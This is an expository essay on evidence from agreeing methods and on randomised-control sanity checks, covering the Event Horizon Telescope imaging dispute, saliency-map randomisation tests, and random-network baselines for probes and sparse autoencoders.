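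1. The earlier detections E have occurred.
2. Both H and H′ explain E to some degree.
3. H and H′ compete, either because they cannot both be true or because H does nothing more to explain E once we assume H′.
4. Given E, H explains R almost perfectly, and H′ explains the absence of R almost perfectly.
5. The new method does give R.

The increase can be negligible, for instance if nobody took the rival seriously. The partly shared row of the table shows why the choice of rival matters. Suppose that edge attribution patching (EAP) gave the first positive result, and that 0.20 of its 0.30 chance of a false positive comes from badly chosen corrupt prompts and 0.10 from the gradient approximation. Exact patching on the same prompts removes the error from the approximation, and the probability that the mechanism is real is then 0.81. Keeping the approximation and changing the corrupt prompts would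 instead remove the larger error, from the prompts. If a real mechanism still passes both tests with probability 0.85, the probability that the mechanism is real becomes 0.85/(0.85 + 0.10), or 0.89. The second plan gives better evidence, even though it looks less impressive in a paper because it uses one method twice.

Thompson (2020), in *Robustness in the Life Sciences*, objects that eliminating rival explanations is a different kind of inference from triangulation, in which researchers infer a common cause from several matching results. Triangulation may better describe what researchers do when they cannot list the rivals. But the common cause could be a shared artefact, so they still have to ask what else might have produced the match.

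### Models that contradict each other

Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like those on Brownian motion, but argues that it fails for many comparisons between models. Suppose two climate models treat clouds in incompatible ways, but both imply that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. The real climate cannot by itself explain what a model implies. The target hypothesis therefore has to be that warming would exceed 2 °C and that both models are adequate for showing this, and not just by luck.

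If a scientist thinks that at most one of the two cloud schemes can be adequate, the target hypothesis has a probability of zero. If the scientist thinks that the difference between the schemes does not matter here, the models were bound to agree, and no rival hypothesis predicts that they would differ. Harris adds that being unsure which case holds does not solve the problem, since neither case provides both a target and a rival.

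This last step seems too quick. A scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters gives some probability to both models being adequate and some to the result depending on the first cloud scheme. The first possibility can serve as the target hypothesis and the second as its rival, and a matching result from the second model counts against the rival. Harris's argument is stronger when applied to scientists who have already decided whether the difference matters.

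Harris also gives an example in which agreement is informative without any such explanation. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and one person after another names the same suspect. Although only one of them can be the witness, the detective should grow more confident with each answer, because it becomes more likely that the witness has spoken. This works only if the room contains a witness and the people in it have not colluded. For models, we would need reason to think that the collection includes an adequate one.

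### Evidence that disagrees

Jacob Stegenga, in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), makes the more practical complaint that agreement may be valuable, but researchers who use several methods often do not get it. Their results may be inconsistent, with one method supporting a hypothesis and another counting against it. Or they may be incongruous, which means they concern such different quantities that it is unclear whether they agree.

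Under the invented rates, ignoring a negative result can make a mechanism seem much more likely than it is. If one method is positive and an independent one is negative, the probability of the mechanism is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.21), or 0.30. This is below the starting point of 0.5 because these methods rarely miss a real mechanism. With two positives and one negative, the probability is 0.56, but an analyst who published only the two positives would make it appear to be 0.90.

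Different interpretability methods often produce results that can't be compared directly. A classifier trained on a layer's activations might predict with 95% accuracy whether a name has occurred before, while patching that layer lowers the logit difference by 0.4. These results don't contradict each other, but there is no standard way to convert them to a common scale. One option is to work out what each candidate explanation predicts for both experiments.

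### The first image of a black hole

In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration published an image of the region around the black hole in the galaxy M87, showing a bright ring around a dark centre. No other instrument had the resolution to check it, so the case for the image rested largely on agreement between different ways of analysing the same observations.

The telescope is a network of radio dishes, and each pair measures one component of the Fourier transform of the sky's brightness, called a visibility. The seven stations that observed M87 in 2017 could measure at most 7 × 6/2 = 21 visibilities at a time. The Earth's rotation adds more, but large gaps remain, so infinitely many images fit the data. Software has to use further assumptions to choose among them.

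*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), the collaboration's paper on the imaging, describes two families of software. CLEAN treats the source as a collection of points. It subtracts the brightest points from a rough first image one after another, looking only inside a window that the analyst has set. Regularized maximum likelihood (RML) methods instead adjust a trial image I to minimize

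J(I) = Σ α_D χ²_D(I) − Σ β_R S_R(I)

where each χ² measures how badly the image fits one type of data and each S rewards a property such as smoothness or sparsity. The weights α and β set the balance.

Four teams, two using mainly CLEAN and two using RML, first worked for seven weeks without discussing their images or data with one another. All four found a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south, but their images differed substantially in the ring's thickness and in how its brightness varied around it. The collaboration then tested one CLEAN pipeline and two RML pipelines on simulated observations of a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, to find settings that recovered the right shape. Only 30 of the 1,008 CLEAN settings tried passed.

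Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, defend this as a robustness argument. CLEAN and RML share few concepts and little code, so they are unlikely to produce the same numerical artefact. The simulations provide discriminant validation, since the methods reconstructed a simulated disc as a disc. Doboszewski and Elder also think that objections to agreement between contradictory models do not apply here. Imaging software can reconstruct discs, rings and a snowman, so it is more like part of the telescope than a theory of the black hole.

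Whether the pipelines could share an error depends on the error:

| Possible source of a false ring | Could the pipelines share it? | Relevant check |
|---|---|---|
| A team copying another's ring | Unlikely in the first stage | Separate teams, though similar training could still lead to similar choices |
| CLEAN's use of point sources | No | Comparison with RML |
| RML's preference for smooth or sparse images | Only the two RML pipelines | Comparison with CLEAN |
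| The assumed total brightness of the central region | Yes | Trying a range of values |
| Gaps between the measured visibilities | Yes | Removing stations, or adding new ones |
| Imaging only a small patch of sky | Yes, to different degrees | Simulated sources larger than the patch |

The main dispute concerns the last two rows. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022) argues that the ring is an artefact of the gaps, and that the narrow field of view helped to create it. The collaboration replied that four independent analyses had also recovered the ring. In *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino answered that one of the four used the collaboration's software, another used essentially the collaboration's method, and a third started from a ring. The remaining analysis produced a ring when it started from a ring or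 a disc, but something else when it started from a single point. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino may be wrong about the black hole, but they were right to ask what the four analyses shared before counting them as separate evidence.

The collaboration's tests on simulated sources do not resolve this dispute. The central structures of those sources all fit within about 70 microarcseconds, so the tests could not show how a narrow field of view affects the image of a larger source. The collaboration argued that bright structure further out would change the visibilities in ways that a narrow image could not fit. Miyoshi and colleagues replied that the collaboration had not published simulations to verify this.

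*An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* from the data in EHT* (2024) reports ring images made from a simulated point source and from noise. If the pipelines produced a ring whatever the data, their agreement would be worthless as evidence. However, the critics' evidence is weakened because the simulated data were first calibrated against a ring, which may have helped produce the rings in the images.

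Adding stations to the telescope, one in Greenland in 2018 and two in Arizona and France in 2021, provided better evidence. The new stations changed the gaps in its coverage, which no new algorithm for the 2017 data could have done. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues, 2025) used seven algorithms and found a ring of 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds in 2017, 2018 and 2021, although the distribution of brightness around it changed. If the gaps had created the ring, its size should probably have changed with them. The same collaboration did all this work, so some shared assumptions remain.

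Even in 2019 the agreement covered only some features of the image. *Can the EHT M87 results be used to test general relativity?* (2020) points out that fitting simple geometric shapes to the data gave a ring width of about 10–20% of the diameter, while the imaging algorithms gave 30–50%. Both approaches gave a diameter near 40 microarcseconds. The collaboration blurred the sharper images to match CLEAN's resolution and averaged the three images, which removed detail the pipelines might not agree on.

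### What interpretability methods share

A similar table for interpretability needs three more methods. ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023), works backwards from the output through a network's edges. It patches each edge with its value from a corrupt run and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded activations to predict a property, such as whether a name has occurred before. Weight analysis works out what a component could do from its weights, for example by multiplying a head's matrices to see whether attending to a name would raise that name's logit.

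The table describes typical uses:

| Method | Gradient approximation | Corrupt inputs | Reconstruction objective | Task prompts | Human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | No | Yes | No | Yes | To interpret the circuit |
| EAP | Yes, at one point | Yes | No | Yes | To interpret the circuit |
| EAP-IG | Yes, averaged over several points | Yes | No | Yes | To interpret the circuit |
| Probe | No | No | No | Yes | To define the property |
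| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | Yes | Often, to select latents | To name latents, unless a language model does it |
| Weight analysis | No | No | No | Often, to select components | To interpret the weights |
| Behavioural test | No | No | No | Yes, preferably new ones | To set the expected answers |

EAP and EAP-IG are near-duplicates. Their agreement is evidence against one specific error, that the slope at a single point misrepresents the whole path between the clean and corrupt prompts. It isn't evidence against errors caused by a corrupt prompt that changes more than the analyst intended. For example, if the corrupt prompt also makes the sentence less natural, both methods may pick out edges that respond to the unnatural wording.

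ACDC and EAP differ more. ACDC measures the effect of each patch directly, so it can expose an error in EAP's gradient approximation. It also tests edges after removing others, while EAP scores every edge in the intact network, so the two may treat backup heads differently. But they usually use the same prompts, corrupted inputs and output measure. Running three such methods on one set of prompts is like running three imaging pipelines on the 2017 data. New prompt templates, corrupted in a different way, may add more evidence than a fourth algorithm.

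A probe and a patching experiment make a good pair because each can rule out an important artefact of the other. A probe may find information in the activations that the network never uses. This becomes much less likely if changing the activation along the probe's direction alters the answer as predicted. Patching may disrupt the network by creating a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. This disruption cannot explain the probe's success, because the probe reads activations from ordinary runs.

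Probes and sparse autoencoders are partly independent of each other. An autoencoder is trained without labels for the property, so a latent that matches the probe is some evidence that the probe did not learn the property from its labels alone. But both methods usually represent a feature as a direction, and both may detect a different property that always accompanies the intended one in the prompts. If every repeated name in the data is also the subject of its clause, neither method can distinguish repetition from being the subject. Running EAP on an autoencoder's latents does not check the autoencoder independently, because the resulting circuit depends on the autoencoder's reconstruction objective as well as on EAP's gradient approximation.

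Behavioural tests are easy to run and can rule out a particular rival explanation. On the prompt about John and Mary, for example, the network might be choosing the second name. Swapping the first two names puts Mary first but leaves the right answer unchanged, so a network following this rule would now fail. Passing the test gives little evidence about which heads produce the answer, since many mechanisms would give the same answers.

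Weight analysis and patching share the fewest assumptions. A poorly chosen corrupt prompt cannot create a copying pattern in the weights, and patching can show whether a head that could copy names does so on real text. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if the analyst examines only the weights of heads that patching has already picked out and accepts any pattern that seems to fit. The analyst can guard against this by stating the expected pattern in advance and looking for it in all 144 heads.

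## Randomised-model tests for saliency maps and attribution methods

Two attribution methods may agree because both respond mainly to the input and hardly at all to the network. An edge detector, the extreme case, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, yet its output can look very like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge-detector output with saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, and found a striking resemblance for some popular methods. A picture of a bird with its outline highlighted looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", even if no classifier was used to produce it.

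They proposed a control that does not require knowing the correct explanation: destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes.

### Randomising the weights

The model parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image, using the trained network.
2. Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, keeping its architecture.
3. Compute a map for the same image with the same method.
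4. Measure how similar the two maps are, and average over many images.

If the maps are nearly the same, the method cannot help anyone debug the network, since a broken network would get the same explanation as a working one.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in three ways. In one, they replaced all the weights at once. In cascading randomisation, they started with the output layer and worked down, leaving each layer random as they continued, which took 17 stages in Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the rest, to find out which layers a method depends on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes an alternative, shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement.

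They compared the maps by Spearman's rank correlation, using both the signed scores and their absolute values. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same place in both maps. The other measure correlates the maps' histograms of gradients (HOGs), which record the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a map.

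To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero, so zero is the right baseline for noise. But it is a low baseline, because two maps that both trace the outlines in a photograph will score well above zero whatever the network does.

### Which methods passed

The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and two smaller ones, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron. Adebayo and colleagues trained the smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

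| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to the pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer | Map changes (pass) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two scores | Almost no change (fail) |
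| Input × gradient | Pixel value times gradient | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient between a baseline image and the input, times the difference between them | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |

One test used Inception v4, trained to predict children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one whose weights were all random. Such a map could not have helped a doctor check the trained network's reasoning.

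Grad-CAM's pass in the table depends on the other evidence, because on Inception v3 its structural similarity was about as high as that of the two failing methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original software that had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were random. Their own maps for Guided Backpropagation still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. Guided Backpropagation therefore does fail, but the original claim that its maps never change, however much of the network is random, was too strong.

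### Training on shuffled labels

A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, so it is a rather crude comparison. In the data randomisation test, their second, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same architecture until it reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

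This test checks whether a saliency map depends on the relation between images and labels. Suppose a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its map for a scan is the same as the map from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only the map from the shuffled-label network might well have accepted it. Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients also kept the shape of the digit, although many signs changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing both tests. For some others, the numerical measures showed a difference that was hard to see in the pictures.

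### Why Guided Backpropagation reproduces the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the failure mathematically. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation works back from the class score and lets the gradient through a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive.

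Consider a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. The layer compares each small patch of the image, y, with a set of filters, w, and a filter is active when w·y > 0. On the way back, each active filter adds a copy of itself to the map at that patch, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class score. Half of these weights are negative, so in the ordinary gradient the copies largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative half. What remains is an average of random filters that all happen to point towards the patch. Their components at right angles to y cancel, and the components along y add up:

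E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights, and the factor 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. Each patch comes back approximately unchanged except for its scale, and together the patches form the image, whichever class is chosen.

A random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, but a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. This is because each unit in the fully connected network takes the whole image as input, and averaging random vectors recovers a small patch far more easily than a large image.

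Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so uniform areas disappear from the map and it looks more like an outline. Yet in VGG-16, another image classifier, Nie and colleagues found that the map was almost the same whether the layers after the convolutional layers were trained or random. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

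### Why other methods lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same problem, with a different cause, in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP distributes the class score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. A common variant counts only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the scores by a non-negative matrix. The product of many such matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix.

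An invented example with two units per layer shows the effect. Let every layer have the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and start with all the relevance on "cat" or all of it on "dog":

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" (1, 0) | Starting from "dog" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

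After five layers the two explanations are nearly the same. In the limit the product is C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. For any starting vector v,

Cv = (γ·v) c

so v can change only the length or the sign of the result. Normalising the map removes the length as well. The last layers decide between cat and dog, and they end up with almost no influence on the map.

Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one, using 200 images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The structural similarity between the two maps was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and PatternAttribution failed. DeepLIFT, which measures differences from a reference input, passed. It lets positive and negative contributions mix, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it converged too.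 This result makes their explanation more convincing than the theorem alone would, because the theorem describes an infinite product and real networks have finitely many layers.

The result also affects how much weight to give agreement between methods. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation both use the rule that keeps only positive contributions. If both highlight the cat in a photograph, their agreement is almost no evidence about why the network chose "cat" over "dog", because both would produce nearly the same map for "dog".

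### Multiplying by the input

Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients are harder to judge, because part of their score comes directly from the image. Take the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ at x = (10, 0.1), and change its weights from (1, 2) to (−1.5, 0.5):

| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (−1.5, 0.5) | Order of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute values | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | Reversed |
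| Input × gradient, absolute values | 10 and 0.2 | 15 and 0.05 | Unchanged |
| Input × gradient, with signs | 10 and 0.2 | −15 and 0.05 | Reversed |

The output falls from 10.2 to −14.95, so the model has changed a great deal. But since x₁ is a hundred times larger than x₂, it keeps the larger absolute score unless the second weight is more than a hundred times the size of the first. The rank correlation between the two explanations is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signs. Input × gradient is correct here, because in a linear model it gives exactly what each term adds to the output, and the x₁ term is larger in absolute value both before and after randomisation. High similarity can therefore reflect either a property of the input or a fault in the method.

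*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) raised this problem in reply to a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). The workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had concluded that local explanation methods produce similar explanations for random and trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, pointed to two choices in its analysis.

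Integrated Gradients with a black baseline image gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If two sets of non-negative scores are zero at the same 80% of pixels and unrelated elsewhere, their rank correlation is still about 0.98.

The other choice was to take absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly first removed the black pixels but kept the absolute values, and the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised. It went no lower because both maps still contain the input as a factor. Multiplying the same images by two unrelated random vectors gave products with an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero even with the black pixels included.

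*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the correlation both with and without absolute values. Which version matters depends on how people use the map. A user who needs to know whether a pixel counted for or against a class needs the signs, which do depend on the weights. A map that shows only absolute values can mislead someone into thinking a random network's explanation is sensible.

### Dependence on the task

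Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images used in the original test made it unfair. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, but the map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it influences both the trained network and the images used in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore defined the effect of training on the map for an image x as an average over tasks t:

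Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

S is the saliency map, M_t the network trained on task t, and M′ the random network. The original test covers only ordinary tasks, for which the difference may be small.

They added tasks in which a trained network should attend to different parts of the image than a random one. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed by this standard.

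These examples refute only the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. Nie and colleagues had already traced its maps to the convolutional layers, and training on espressos and baboons could change those layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks on one image, so their tasks do not address the more serious complaint that the method gives nearly the same map for different classes in one network. They concluded that a carefully conducted test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

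### What randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients on this occlusion test, but worse on the randomisation test.

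Some of the gradient's advantage on randomisation may come from noise. For two windows A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, structural similarity is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is usually tiny. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent score, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise. Such a method would fail Schuster and Boge's requirement that similar cases get similar explanations.

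Binder and colleagues also showed that cascading from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place:

- If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, nothing built on top of them can respond to it. A lake or a lawn that was irrelevant before randomisation should remain irrelevant.
- Skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.
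- Strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger. By the formula in their theorem, if the strong ones make a positive total contribution, the weak ones match or exceed it at most about 3% of the time.

The point about skip connections applies to language models too, since GPT-2 small's residual stream leaves a path around any single randomised layer.

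Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, though they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They would use the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has any effect. This seems right, but the occlusion test is not a sound basis for ranking either. When a photograph contains only one object, blurring its outline will usually hurt the prediction, so a method that traces outlines could do well without depending on the class. Binder and colleagues' argument also does not fully account for the results of Sixt and colleagues. Shared lower layers would make the maps for "cat" and "dog" somewhat similar, but the converging methods made them almost identical.

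Hedström and colleagues proposed a fix for the test in 2024. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, they average the results over noisy copies of each input, which makes the maps more stable. This should reduce the advantage of methods whose maps vary erratically between copies. It would not catch a method that returned pure noise, since averages of unrelated noise are still unrelated, and it does not address skip connections.

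### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely run the test when they introduce a method, but they run it in different ways. *Unifying VXAI* lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes versions that randomise layers from the top down, from the bottom up or individually. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. More recent papers apply it to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as GPT-2 processes tokens.

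Whether a method passes can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the new and original maps was negative, and the highest-scoring tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which on its own would look like a clear failure. The cosine is high because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. Two unrelated positive maps whose scores vary by about 20% around their mean will have a cosine of about 0.96.

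*Playing the network backward* (2026) follows Binder and colleagues in leaving out structural similarity, and uses rank correlation and gradient histograms on 565 images. It still takes absolute values, so Sundararajan and Taly's objection applies to methods that multiply by the input. The fully randomised ResNet-50 gave the same output whichever parts of the image were removed, so LIME and SHAP produced constant maps, and the similarity scores were zero only by convention. These maps were correct, since no region mattered, but they are little evidence of how well the two methods explain a trained network.

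*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises the weights of ten randomly chosen layers, using 32 images per seed, and adds a test that shuffles each image's pixels. An edge detector would pass the pixel test because shuffling destroys the edges, so that test cannot replace randomising the weights.

### What a pass or a failure shows

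Passing the test shows only that a method's output depends on the weights, but some researchers infer more. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascading test on a new kind of vision transformer, found low similarity, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

A saliency method can pass a randomised-model test and still produce incorrect maps. Suppose a method computes the ordinary gradient and then flips the map from left to right, which puts nearly every score at the wrong pixel. The method flips the maps of the trained and random networks in the same way, so each pair of scores stays together and the rank correlation between the maps doesn't change. The flipped gradient therefore passes whenever the ordinary gradient does. To find out whether a map is correct, researchers need some independent knowledge of what the network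 uses.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the network's behaviour changed and the measure was suitable. A failure rules out uses of the method that depend on the randomised weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces such failures to modified backpropagation rules and gives Guided Backpropagation as its example.

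Maps that fail these tests may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they represent the input information used in a decision rather than scoring the inputs, and notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. If so, a Guided Backpropagation map could show that the outline of the panda got through the convolutional layers, but not why the network answered "panda" or "busby".

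## Randomised controls for sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis of the scan identified some points in the salmon's brain as significant predictors of the emotional situations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability tools are open to similar mistakes. They recommend the control used for saliency maps, which is to repeat the whole analysis on a random network.

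### Film reviews in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then took each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and correlated them with the sentiment of the reviews (positive or negative). Some correlations were nominally significant (p < 0.05). A probe on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

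The correlations have the same problem as the salmon study, which ran many tests without correcting for their number. Suppose an analyst checks 20 components in each of 12 layers. Even if no component is related to sentiment, about 12 of the 240 tests will reach p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach that threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each correlation would need p < 0.0002, or a size of about 0.21. Méloux and colleagues left the correction out on purpose and do not expect their correlations to survive it.

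No such correction will stop the probe from succeeding, because the random network still receives the review. The network starts from a random vector for each word and uses the same one every time the word occurs. The average over a sentence therefore still carries information about which words it contains, and a classifier can learn that the vector for "terrible" tends to come with bad reviews. The analyst has to compare the probe with probes on random networks to find out whether training the network added anything.

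The test repeats the analysis on B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result. Méloux and colleagues used 100 in each of three experiments:

| What the probe predicts | Network | Against simple guessing | Against random networks |
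|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Every layer far better | Final layers significantly better |

The sentiment result is consistent with BERT having learned a representation of sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over words suits a random network well because the words in a film review, even without their order, reveal a lot about its sentiment. But the probe's better-than-chance accuracy alone is no evidence that training produced what the probe found.

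### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from every stage of training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

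- the trained model
- a model with new random weights, which had the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it stood before any training
- a noise control, with trained weights but a fresh random embedding every time a token occurred, so that the same token never looked the same twice

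The latents were scored by fuzzing, in which a language model reads texts with some tokens marked and judges from a latent's label whether the marked tokens activate it. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits earlier work where such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

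Random networks got these scores with simpler latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds only to "gave" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. A label like "the word 'gave'" is easy to write and makes predictions easy, so it earns a high score even if the network has computed nothing.

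Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score because the noise control also had high entropy. A latent that fires on unrelated tokens looks abstract by this measure. Heap and colleagues present the entropy measure as a first attempt. They conclude that a high average score does not show that autoencoders learn more from trained transformers than from random ones, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more.

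### Autoencoders with random parts

A different control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines. The frozen decoder uses fixed random directions for its latents. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, which largely determine what activates each latent, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

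The scores below are for BatchTopK autoencoders (a variant of TopK) with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. Sparse probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most useful latent, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

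| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, a language model labelled each latent and then used the label to predict which of 100 texts would activate that latent. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

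Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline matches trained autoencoders on every metric. They also made 30 comparisons across two language models, and the trained autoencoder was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

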